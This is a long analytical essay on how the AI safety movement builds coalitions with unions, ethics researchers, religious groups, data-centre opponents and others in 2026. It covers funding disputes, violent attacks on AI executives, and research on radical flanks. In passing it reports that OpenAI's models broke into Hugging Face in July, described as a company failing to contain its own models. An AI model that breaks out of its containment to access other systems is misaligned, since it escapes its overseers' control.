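Tyler Johnston, who founded a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said it had never taken money from Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he also said that insurers refused to cover the group because of news coverage of OpenAI's subpoena. A group can therefore lose insurers' trust even when nothing has been proved against it.

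The groups that received subpoenas were so varied that the theory of one hidden backer became less plausible. One was the San Francisco Foundation, whose chief impact officer said it had criticised OpenAI out of concern for assets meant for charity, an issue that has little to do with superintelligence. In this case, the critics probably protected one another's credibility by being so varied.

### Weak claims from allies

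Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who badly misunderstood the situation. He cited data centres' water use as an example of a subject on which the two sides disagree.

People who quote very different figures for data centres' water use may all be counting something real. Some data centres evaporate water to cool their machines, and many power stations consume water to generate the electricity, so an estimate that includes the power stations can be several times higher than one that covers only the site. On either count, farms use far more water nationally than data centres do, but a large new site can still be a problem for a town with a small supply. "AI is draining the country's water" is therefore a weak claim, while "this data centre would strain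 our reservoir" may be a strong one, depending on the cooling system and the reservoir.

An engineer who hears a coalition repeat the national claim may trust it less on loss of control, which she can't check as easily. A resident at a planning meeting might be more annoyed by a campaigner who tells her not to worry about water. Both reactions are plausible guesses, and Nguyen's warning is based on experience rather than measurement. A coalition can avoid some of the trouble by asking companies to publish each site's water use, which its members can demand without agreeing on a figure.

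Safety advocates also use disputed numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Daniel Castro objects that no historical record or model can be used to calculate such a number. He is right that the figure is a judgement. Even a coalition that never mentioned water would still have to persuade experts who consider its central claim its weakest.

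### Threats and violence

The worst embarrassments so far have come from people worried about extinction rather than from newcomers worried about jobs or water. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips emerged in which he called it fitting, given how AI companies were racing one another, for people to go to their laboratories and "burn them down". The Center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people who learned of the danger would reasonably want to shut AI down.

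The alleged threat behind OpenAI's lockdown in November 2025 reportedly came from a senior member of Stop AI, which joined PauseAI in condemning violence.

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Police also arrested two people for shooting at the house within the next two days, but they reportedly had no connection with him.

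Reactions to the attack also differed by audience, with people in the AI world condemning it and many Instagram and Reddit users cheering it. Transformer's article suggests that a broader movement might have prevented such violence by giving angry people something useful to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to comparable attacks on oil executives. This is possible, but the suspect had already found a group that offers lawful protest, and that evidently did not prevent the attack.

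Some violent talk may come from outside the movement. According to Obsolete, Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected Build American AI to an X account called "John Doomer". Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, the account responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. If Johnston and Lorenz are right, safety groups can lose credibility because of fake extremists created by their opponents.

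### Do extremists hurt moderates?

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or damage that a movement's most extreme members do to its moderates. Extremists might make the whole movement look dangerous, or make the moderates look reasonable by comparison.

The main experimental evidence comes from *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), which reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants first read about an activist group whose aim and tactics were each either moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description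 of a second, peaceful group.

Radical tactics hurt the group that used them but helped the peaceful one. In the climate experiment, average support for the peaceful group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 when the other group was destructive, and willingness to act for it rose from 48.9 to 53.1. These effects are small, and in both experiments the gain in support was about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers varied. Radical aims made no consistent difference, and support for the wider cause did not fall.

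Other experiments agree only in part. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people in Britain a story about protests over university catering, and 455 people in the United States one about fracking. A radical group increased support for the moderates in the British study, but the American study found only that support for the radicals fell. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the cause itself. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a later pair of studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme climate protests put people off the activists, but the studies found no evidence of damage to the movement.

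In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same people before and after, and 1,415 answered both times. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. A United Nations climate conference held at the same time may have caused some of that rise. Better evidence of the protest's effect is that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. They did not become more favourable to climate policies, so the protest may have helped the organisation without increasing support for its demands.

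None of this research was about AI, and the benefit depends on the public seeing radicals and moderates as separate groups, which may not happen with AI groups. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents convince the public that the two are one group. Participants in their experiments read separate descriptions of two groups, and Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth were both well known. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and are much less familiar. Leicht thinks the public is very unlikely to tell AI groups apart when the same donors support both the protesters and the policy experts.

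Widening makes it harder for groups to stay distinct if it puts more of them on one platform. PauseAI's ban on illegal activity and the Center for AI Safety's quick break with Sherman are attempts to stay distinct, and Simpson and colleagues suspect that such distancing would strengthen the benefit moderate groups get from a radical flank. But the tactics they tested were far less extreme than an attack on someone's home, and it would be reckless to assume the same pattern holds for attempted murder.

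### Where credibility has grown

In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, a common complaint was that the field was too insular. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that outsiders struggle to know how far to trust the field's stated motives, because those motives often lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking.

Independent allies partly address doubts about a coalition's credibility. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. These organisations share some of the fear of AI, which makes it harder for an official to dismiss that fear as an invention of effective altruists. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has also brought in people from outside the usual donor community. Its co-founders include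 Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty, and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact, alongside Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. That should reduce its dependence on safety donors, although a list of founders doesn't show who funds what. No one has measured whether the signatories or the co-founders make officials more trusting.

The gains measured in late 2026 mostly have a cause other than widening. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that brought PauseAI many volunteers. According to Obsolete, the message got more than 100 million views in a day. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes that result and Nate Soares's account of a meeting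 he had planned with one member of Congress. At least six members came in with questions, whereas Soares had previously had to fight for lawmakers' attention.

Widening explains little of this. Coxon's warning was about extinction, and it was credible because he had worked on the technology and had given up his job. Representative Greg Casar had already taken up the subject after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which doesn't appeal to concerns about jobs or children. Castro argues that the new warnings continue an old argument without adding evidence. That is a fair point about the probability of extinction, but the July break-in at Hugging Face was new evidence that a leading company could fail to contain its own models.

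A broad coalition gave the warning another audience. Curi (2026) reported in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that Coxon would join Sanders and Bannon at an event on 15 September, the day of the Future of Life Institute's assembly in Washington. Trump was not persuaded and had rejected an international slowdown by the following week.

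## How does widening change relations with allies?

At a panel that Sanders hosted in late April 2026, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute used the name "Bernie to Bannon coalition" for the alliance that brought Coxon, Sanders and Bannon to one event that September. Bender and Hanna (2026) played the clip a few days after the panel in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, and Hanna responded to the phrase with "endless screaming".

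Emily Bender helped write the 2023 reply to the pause letter, and Alex Hanna directs research at the institute that published it. Both campaign against harms that safety groups have since added to their agendas, but they still reject the alliance. Adding a harm to a shared text doesn't necessarily win over people who already work on that harm, and it can put off people who joined for other reasons.

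### AI ethics and civil-rights groups

Researchers on AI ethics and civil-rights campaigners want companies and governments to answer for biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. They share the safety groups' distrust of the largest AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power". Avoiding such concentration is one of the Declaration's five themes.

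In 2023, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and then also chief adviser to the AI Now Institute, mocked the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction as technology leaders overpromising their product. In March 2026, Hardin listed her among the Declaration's endorsers. She may not have changed her mind about extinction, since the Declaration doesn't mention it. The 2023 statement was easy to see as advertising because the heads of three leading laboratories had signed it. The Future of Life Institute kept the industry out of the New Orleans meeting, which probably helped with critics like Whittaker.

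Others still refuse to join. Bender expects that nobody will ever build a superintelligence, so she thinks Sanders is using his influence to fight an imaginary danger. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her complaining that companies' warnings of danger to humanity draw attention away from environmental destruction and labour exploitation. Nathalie Maréchal, a digital-rights researcher and the podcast's guest, objects that talk of AI seizing control excuses the people who build it and profit from it. She points out that nobody in debates about nuclear weapons imagines the bombs making the decisions. She also distrusts effective altruists' funding of think tanks, fellowships and primary campaigns, and thinks progressives who join them against the technology industry's right wing have fallen for the "enemy of my enemy is my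 friend fallacy".

Bender's forecast already looks weaker than it did in May. On the podcast, Hanna dismissed a panellist's statement that the leading companies use AI to write almost all their code. Within weeks, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its systems, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter, which covers research on AI consciousness. Maréchal's point about responsibility is better, though it applies more to Sanders's panel than to the Declaration, which includes criminal penalties for executives and a rule against using AI to avoid liability. Maréchal also distrusts the donors, and a longer list of harms would not change that.

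### Unions and artists

Unions mostly want control over how employers use AI, and they can bargain for it themselves. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes what Hollywood's actors and writers won by striking in 2023. Actors gained control over whether studios create digital replicas of them, and a right to payment if studios do. Studios can't replace writers with generative AI, though writers may use it with permission. Such a contract doesn't require Congress to act, and it covers existing models, which a pause would leave on the market.

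Brian Merchant, a labour and technology journalist, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, would have no clear answer if asked what AI policy they wanted. That is a little unfair, since the AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached eight policies to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, though it is harder to rally people behind eight policies than behind one.

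The Tech Institute's supplement also stresses AI's limitations and denies that it can replace the knowledge and experience that many jobs require, a view few safety campaigners would accept. A legislator might therefore hear one ally say that AI can't do a nurse's job and another warn that it will soon be doing every job. Even if both allies wanted the same law, a company's lobbyist could use either one's testimony against the other. Merchant said Sanders's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

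Some union leaders think a broader coalition is worth the awkwardness. Randi Weingarten told Nguyen that her teachers' union could put only so much pressure on legislators by itself, even over child safety, and that legislators would be more nervous about several unions, religious groups and political opponents acting together. The unions and at least two safety groups all opposed the federal preemption draft in June.

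Elections have strained the relationship more. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Volunteers for a candidate whom safety money helped defeat have reason to doubt the next invitation to a joint protest.

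### Religious and conservative family groups

These groups want to protect children, family life and the special standing of human beings. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Someone who believes that would consider superintelligence wrong even if it were safe. Such an ally may oppose it more firmly than a safety researcher does today, but may also oppose lifting the ban once scientists agree that the danger has passed.

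Evangelical leaders such as Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore endorsed the Declaration, and in 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. Family groups also give the coalition a route to Republican politicians. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis supported an AI Bill of Rights that would require a parent's permission for children to hold accounts with companion chatbots. The bill passed the state senate, but the speaker of the house refused to hold a vote, and a group from Humans First went to his office to demand one, according to Spitfire News.

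Some opponents of the Florida bill object to age verification, an issue on which family groups and civil-liberties groups conflict. A company that must treat children differently has to find out which users are children. Maréchal (2026), in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, explains that companies can collect official identity documents or estimate age from a photo of the user's face. Face-based estimates are wrong for many people, and people can't change their faces if the data leaks. Brokers could also sell the data to government agencies, which would otherwise need a subpoena to get it. A system could reveal only whether someone is over 18 and then delete the other data, but Maréchal expects many companies to choose something cheaper unless the law requires this approach.

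The Declaration avoids the problem by leaving out age checks, which a bill could not do. A parents' group and a privacy group might sign the same principle on child protection and then testify against each other on the bill, and the safety group that recruited them both would have to take a side or stay away. The obvious compromise is to require yes-or-no age checks, although Maréchal would reject any age checks under the current administration.

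### Local opponents of data centres

Most local opponents of data centres want to stop a particular one from being built in a particular place. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a billion-dollar data centre. More than a hundred spoke, almost two-thirds of them about water. The developer later withdrew. Companies cancelled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, according to a count by the news site Heatmap cited in Understanding AI.

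On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, most of them in Ohio. Before the vote, Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026) counted 28 that would restrict data centres and 13 that would make building them easier. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that at least 33 municipalities voted to keep data centres out and that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters rejected development. It exaggerates in describing nearly all the results as bans or halts, because the Illinois measures and some others were only advisory.

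Many of these voters were worried about electricity bills, water or noise. Others made an argument closer to that of the civil-rights groups. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mother Jones that companies choose "marginalized and predominantly Black communities" for data centres. Black-led groups in Memphis had already challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site there. They wanted a say in whether anyone built data centres at all, a demand close to the Declaration's call for public consent to superintelligence.

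So far the local campaigns have done little to slow AI. CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026) reports that American data-centre capacity under construction grew by 48 per cent between December 2025 and June 2026, and an industry analyst expected developers to respond to bans by building elsewhere. A company could also satisfy many opponents by paying for its own electricity or choosing a different town, without making its models any safer.

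Sanders's proposal is national, so developers could not avoid it by moving to another county. In December 2025 more than 200 groups, led by the environmental organisation Food and Water Watch, asked Congress for a federal moratorium, citing electricity bills and the climate. Sanders was the first legislator to back them, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The bill that he and Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March would halt construction until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, protect workers and prevent higher electricity costs. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe.

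The bill cleverly gives each partner something it wants. Local opponents would get an immediate halt to construction, and the other groups would gain leverage because companies couldn't build again until Congress had acted. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends the bill as a model, even though the bill opens with fears similar to those in the extinction statement, which a former adviser to the institute mocked. But one forecaster put the bill's chance of passing at "less than zero", and parts of the left dislike it. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that a moratorium is a tempting shortcut that would not bring democratic control of how AI develops.

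### Safety supporters who like technology

The moratorium on new data centres also divides people who fear superintelligence. Some safety supporters expect a one-year halt to delay the most advanced models by only months, because existing data centres would keep running and companies could spend the construction money on better algorithms or on power stations for later. They also fear that voters and officials will associate AI safety with exaggerated claims about data centres' water use. Others would tolerate parts of a moratorium in return for influence over what local opponents of data centres ask for next.

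The disagreement is partly about what Sanders is campaigning for. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* accepts that Sanders's concern about AI safety is genuine but treats it as revealing that his public statement began with electricity, the environment and jobs. A reader replied that the proposal opens with job loss and existential risk. Both descriptions are accurate, but supporters at home are more likely to have seen the statement.

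Adding jobs to a coalition's remit can also put people off. One reader of Transformer objected that unemployment, however bad, is a matter of AI governance rather than safety. The London marcher who disliked the speeches against big technology companies had a similar complaint. Nobody has counted how many such people have stopped volunteering or giving money. Losing them probably matters more to a small group that depends on them than to a coalition that includes several unions.

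### The clause against AI personhood

Researchers in a small field study whether AI systems could have experiences, and what people would owe them if they did. Their work overlaps with AI safety, and the Center for AI Safety has published a paper on what it calls AI's "functional wellbeing". One of the Declaration's principles rules out legal personhood for AI and adds that "AI systems should not be designed such that they deserve personhood."

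*The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objects to the second half. It argues that a sentient AI would deserve personhood, so the clause amounts to a rule against creating sentient AI. The writer guesses that the institute included it for fear that companies would blame a legally separate AI for harm they cause, or that legal status for AI would concentrate power and weaken human rights.

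The writer thinks ordinary law could deal with both fears. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* describes a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for an "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal structure that would make each AI agent identifiable. They think that when an AI agent causes harm, the hardest legal question will be which AI did it. Corporations already have legal personhood without having feelings, so giving an AI some legal status would not require deciding whether it was conscious.

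The post also complains that the institute left a decision about creating new kinds of minds to "a bunch of Westerners in New Orleans", when it should come out of an international debate. It adds that developers may not be able to choose whether an AI is sentient, because sentience could emerge without anyone intending it.

The same post makes much of the case for the clause. It compares artificial sentience to human cloning and the editing of human genes, where those affected can't speak for themselves, competition pushes people to go first, and large mistakes are permanent. Some philosophers who take AI welfare seriously would also delay creating such systems. Developers make an AI safe by shaping its goals and limiting what it can do, which might seriously wrong a being with moral claims. Conversely, J Bostock, a writer whom the newsletter cites, argues that granting AI systems' requests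 for memory, privacy or the preservation of their values would remove the tools people need to control them. Not building AI that deserves personhood would avoid the choice between treating it decently and staying safe.

The first half is harder to defend when read alongside the second. If a company creates a sentient AI by accident, the second half has failed, but the first still denies that AI legal personhood, regardless of what it deserves. The law could protect the AI without making it a legal person, as anti-cruelty laws do for animals, but the Declaration contains nothing similar for AI.

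Safety groups will struggle to satisfy both welfare researchers and religious allies here. In his encyclical, the Pope denies that AI systems have experiences or feel joy or pain. Cameron Berg, who studies AI consciousness, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that the science is too unsettled for such certainty. Both the Pope and Berg could still accept the second half of the clause. Berg has more reason to want it, because someone who is sure that AI can't be conscious would see no harm for the rule to prevent.

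### Staff and leaders of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute kept the big AI companies out of New Orleans, but other campaigners have tried to win over their employees. Michaël Trazzi, who organised a protest of about 200 people in San Francisco on 21 March 2026, told Understanding AI that he had looked for a demand that company leaders and staff could support. He chose to ask companies to pause if all their competitors did too.

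Trazzi had tested this idea the previous September, when he and Denys Sheremet held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind for two and a half weeks. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate such a pause, and he answered, "I think so." Trazzi says support from Google employees was crucial. No one can know whether Hassabis would have answered differently without the strike.

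AI company employees moved closer to the safety groups' position that summer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories of July's open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", included senior executives. The signatories wanted the government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

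Keeping companies out of New Orleans didn't stop their employees from wanting a way to slow down, though the July break-in influenced them much more than any campaign did. But the employees' July letter asked for much less than the Declaration, which would prohibit superintelligence, forbid companies to design AI that improves itself on its own, and expose executives to criminal penalties. Someone whose job is to automate AI research can sign the letter and keep doing that job, but would find it harder to explain to colleagues why they signed the Declaration.

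Mustafa Suleyman signed the statement even though he had run AI at Microsoft. His name makes it harder to call the signatories enemies of technology, and could reassure supporters who like technology. It might equally bother allies who joined because the industry had no part in writing the text.

### National-security allies and China

Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Officials who want to keep an American lead support these controls, and so do some safety advocates. A country that is well ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind. A government that tracks chips to enforce export controls also has part of what it would need to check that other countries were keeping to a treaty.

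Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed "Pacing the Frontier", which calls for an international effort, and within days warned about authoritarian governments building "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US". He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model (quoted in Willison, 2026). Supporting an international effort is compatible with keeping the US ahead if the lead allows time for negotiations. But Chinese officials might conclude that the US wants to win first and negotiate afterwards, which would give them little reason to slow down.

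Sanders is trying cooperation, and his April panel included two scholars from China, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. The panelists didn't all agree on the danger. David Krueger, a Canadian professor, said superintelligence, if built, would most likely wipe people out, while Zeng hoped it could be "super altruistic" and live alongside humans and other animals. A treaty would need support from people like Zeng, who might accept safety rules without sharing Krueger's fear.

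Bender doubts that a treaty modelled on nuclear arms control makes sense, because governments would be making promises about what private companies do. But governments already make such promises under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants.

Converge Digest reports that Sanders's bill would also restrict exports of AI computing infrastructure to any country without similar protections. This would stop companies from moving their data centres overseas to avoid a moratorium. The rule differs from the controls that China hawks want because China could in principle qualify for exports by passing strict laws, while a close American ally with weak laws might not. Bannon, who wants to end all exchange of chips and knowledge with China, would presumably find the rule too lenient.

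Peace groups have different reasons to be uneasy. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI in fully autonomous weapons and OpenAI took a Pentagon contract, protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters chanted, "1, 2, 3, 4, we don't want a robot war!" Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes their politics as "still half-formed". Sanders comes from an older version of this movement and, according to Asterisk, wrote to President Reagan in 1982, as mayor of Burlington, that nuclear weapons could destroy all life on the planet.

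People with that history will hear talk of beating China as a case for more military AI. Beating China is also the industry's favourite argument against regulation, and Build American AI's influencers were spreading it in 2026. A safety group that praises America's lead to win votes for chip controls makes that argument more respectable, and may regret doing so when opponents use it against a proposed pause.

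### Keeping left and right together

Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America and was in New Orleans, told Nguyen in March 2026 that he couldn't foresee political opposition to the Declaration from the left or the right. By May, Maréchal was attacking the alliance from the left. She thinks bipartisan policy work under President Trump is "appeasement at best" because the technology industry has helped him dismantle democratic institutions. She sees sharing a platform with Bannon as a reason to stay away.

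Others worry that the left will take over the movement. Another Transformer reader warned against making the fight over AI part of a "broader lefty-activist omnicause", and pointed out that a purely left-wing movement could not persuade a right-wing administration. Trump can still veto bills from the Democratic Congress that takes office in January 2027. A law passed with only one party's votes is also easier to repeal when the other party returns to power, much as Trump rescinded Biden's executive order.

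Some of the pressure comes from the industry's spending. Musk alone spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates in the 2026 midterms, according to Mother Jones. When an AI company's owner gives one party that much money, that party's opponents have a strong reason to campaign against AI, whatever safety groups would prefer.

Data-centre campaigns show how cooperation across parties can work and how it can break down. Clark (2026), in *Data Centers Are on the Ballot*, reports that a Republican and a left-leaning independent founded Conserve Ohio, which helped put bans on the ballot in ten towns. Its supporters needed to agree only on one building rule, and no candidate's name appeared beside it. In Ohio's Senate race, by contrast, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican Jon Husted each accused the other of favouring data centres. Husted backed a bill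 to protect customers from the cost of powering data centres. The House had passed it by 417 votes to 3, but Senate Democrats blocked it. Many observers thought they wanted to deny Husted a success before the election, while their leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill a fraud.

A safety bill could also be blocked even if hardly anyone opposed its contents. A coalition with trusted members in both parties can at least embarrass whichever party is blocking the bill, but it can't remove that party's motive for doing so.

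Humans First tried to organise conservatives and progressives in one group. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting in a New York church that attracted AI engineers as well as neighbours curious about electricity prices. After Sacks's attack, the group became openly conservative and its progressive staff planned their own organisation. Separate groups can speak to their own voters more convincingly, but they can also drift apart more easily, because a conservative group no longer has progressives involved when it decides what to say about China or unions.

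If AI safety became one party's issue, advocates would see some benefits as well as losses. The Democratic legislatures of California, New York and Illinois passed the main state bills on catastrophic risk. But party control doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, and Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) notes that Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium on large data centres. Senator Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, said of Sanders's moratorium that "what they're getting at there is the real concern people have", though he stopped short of supporting it.
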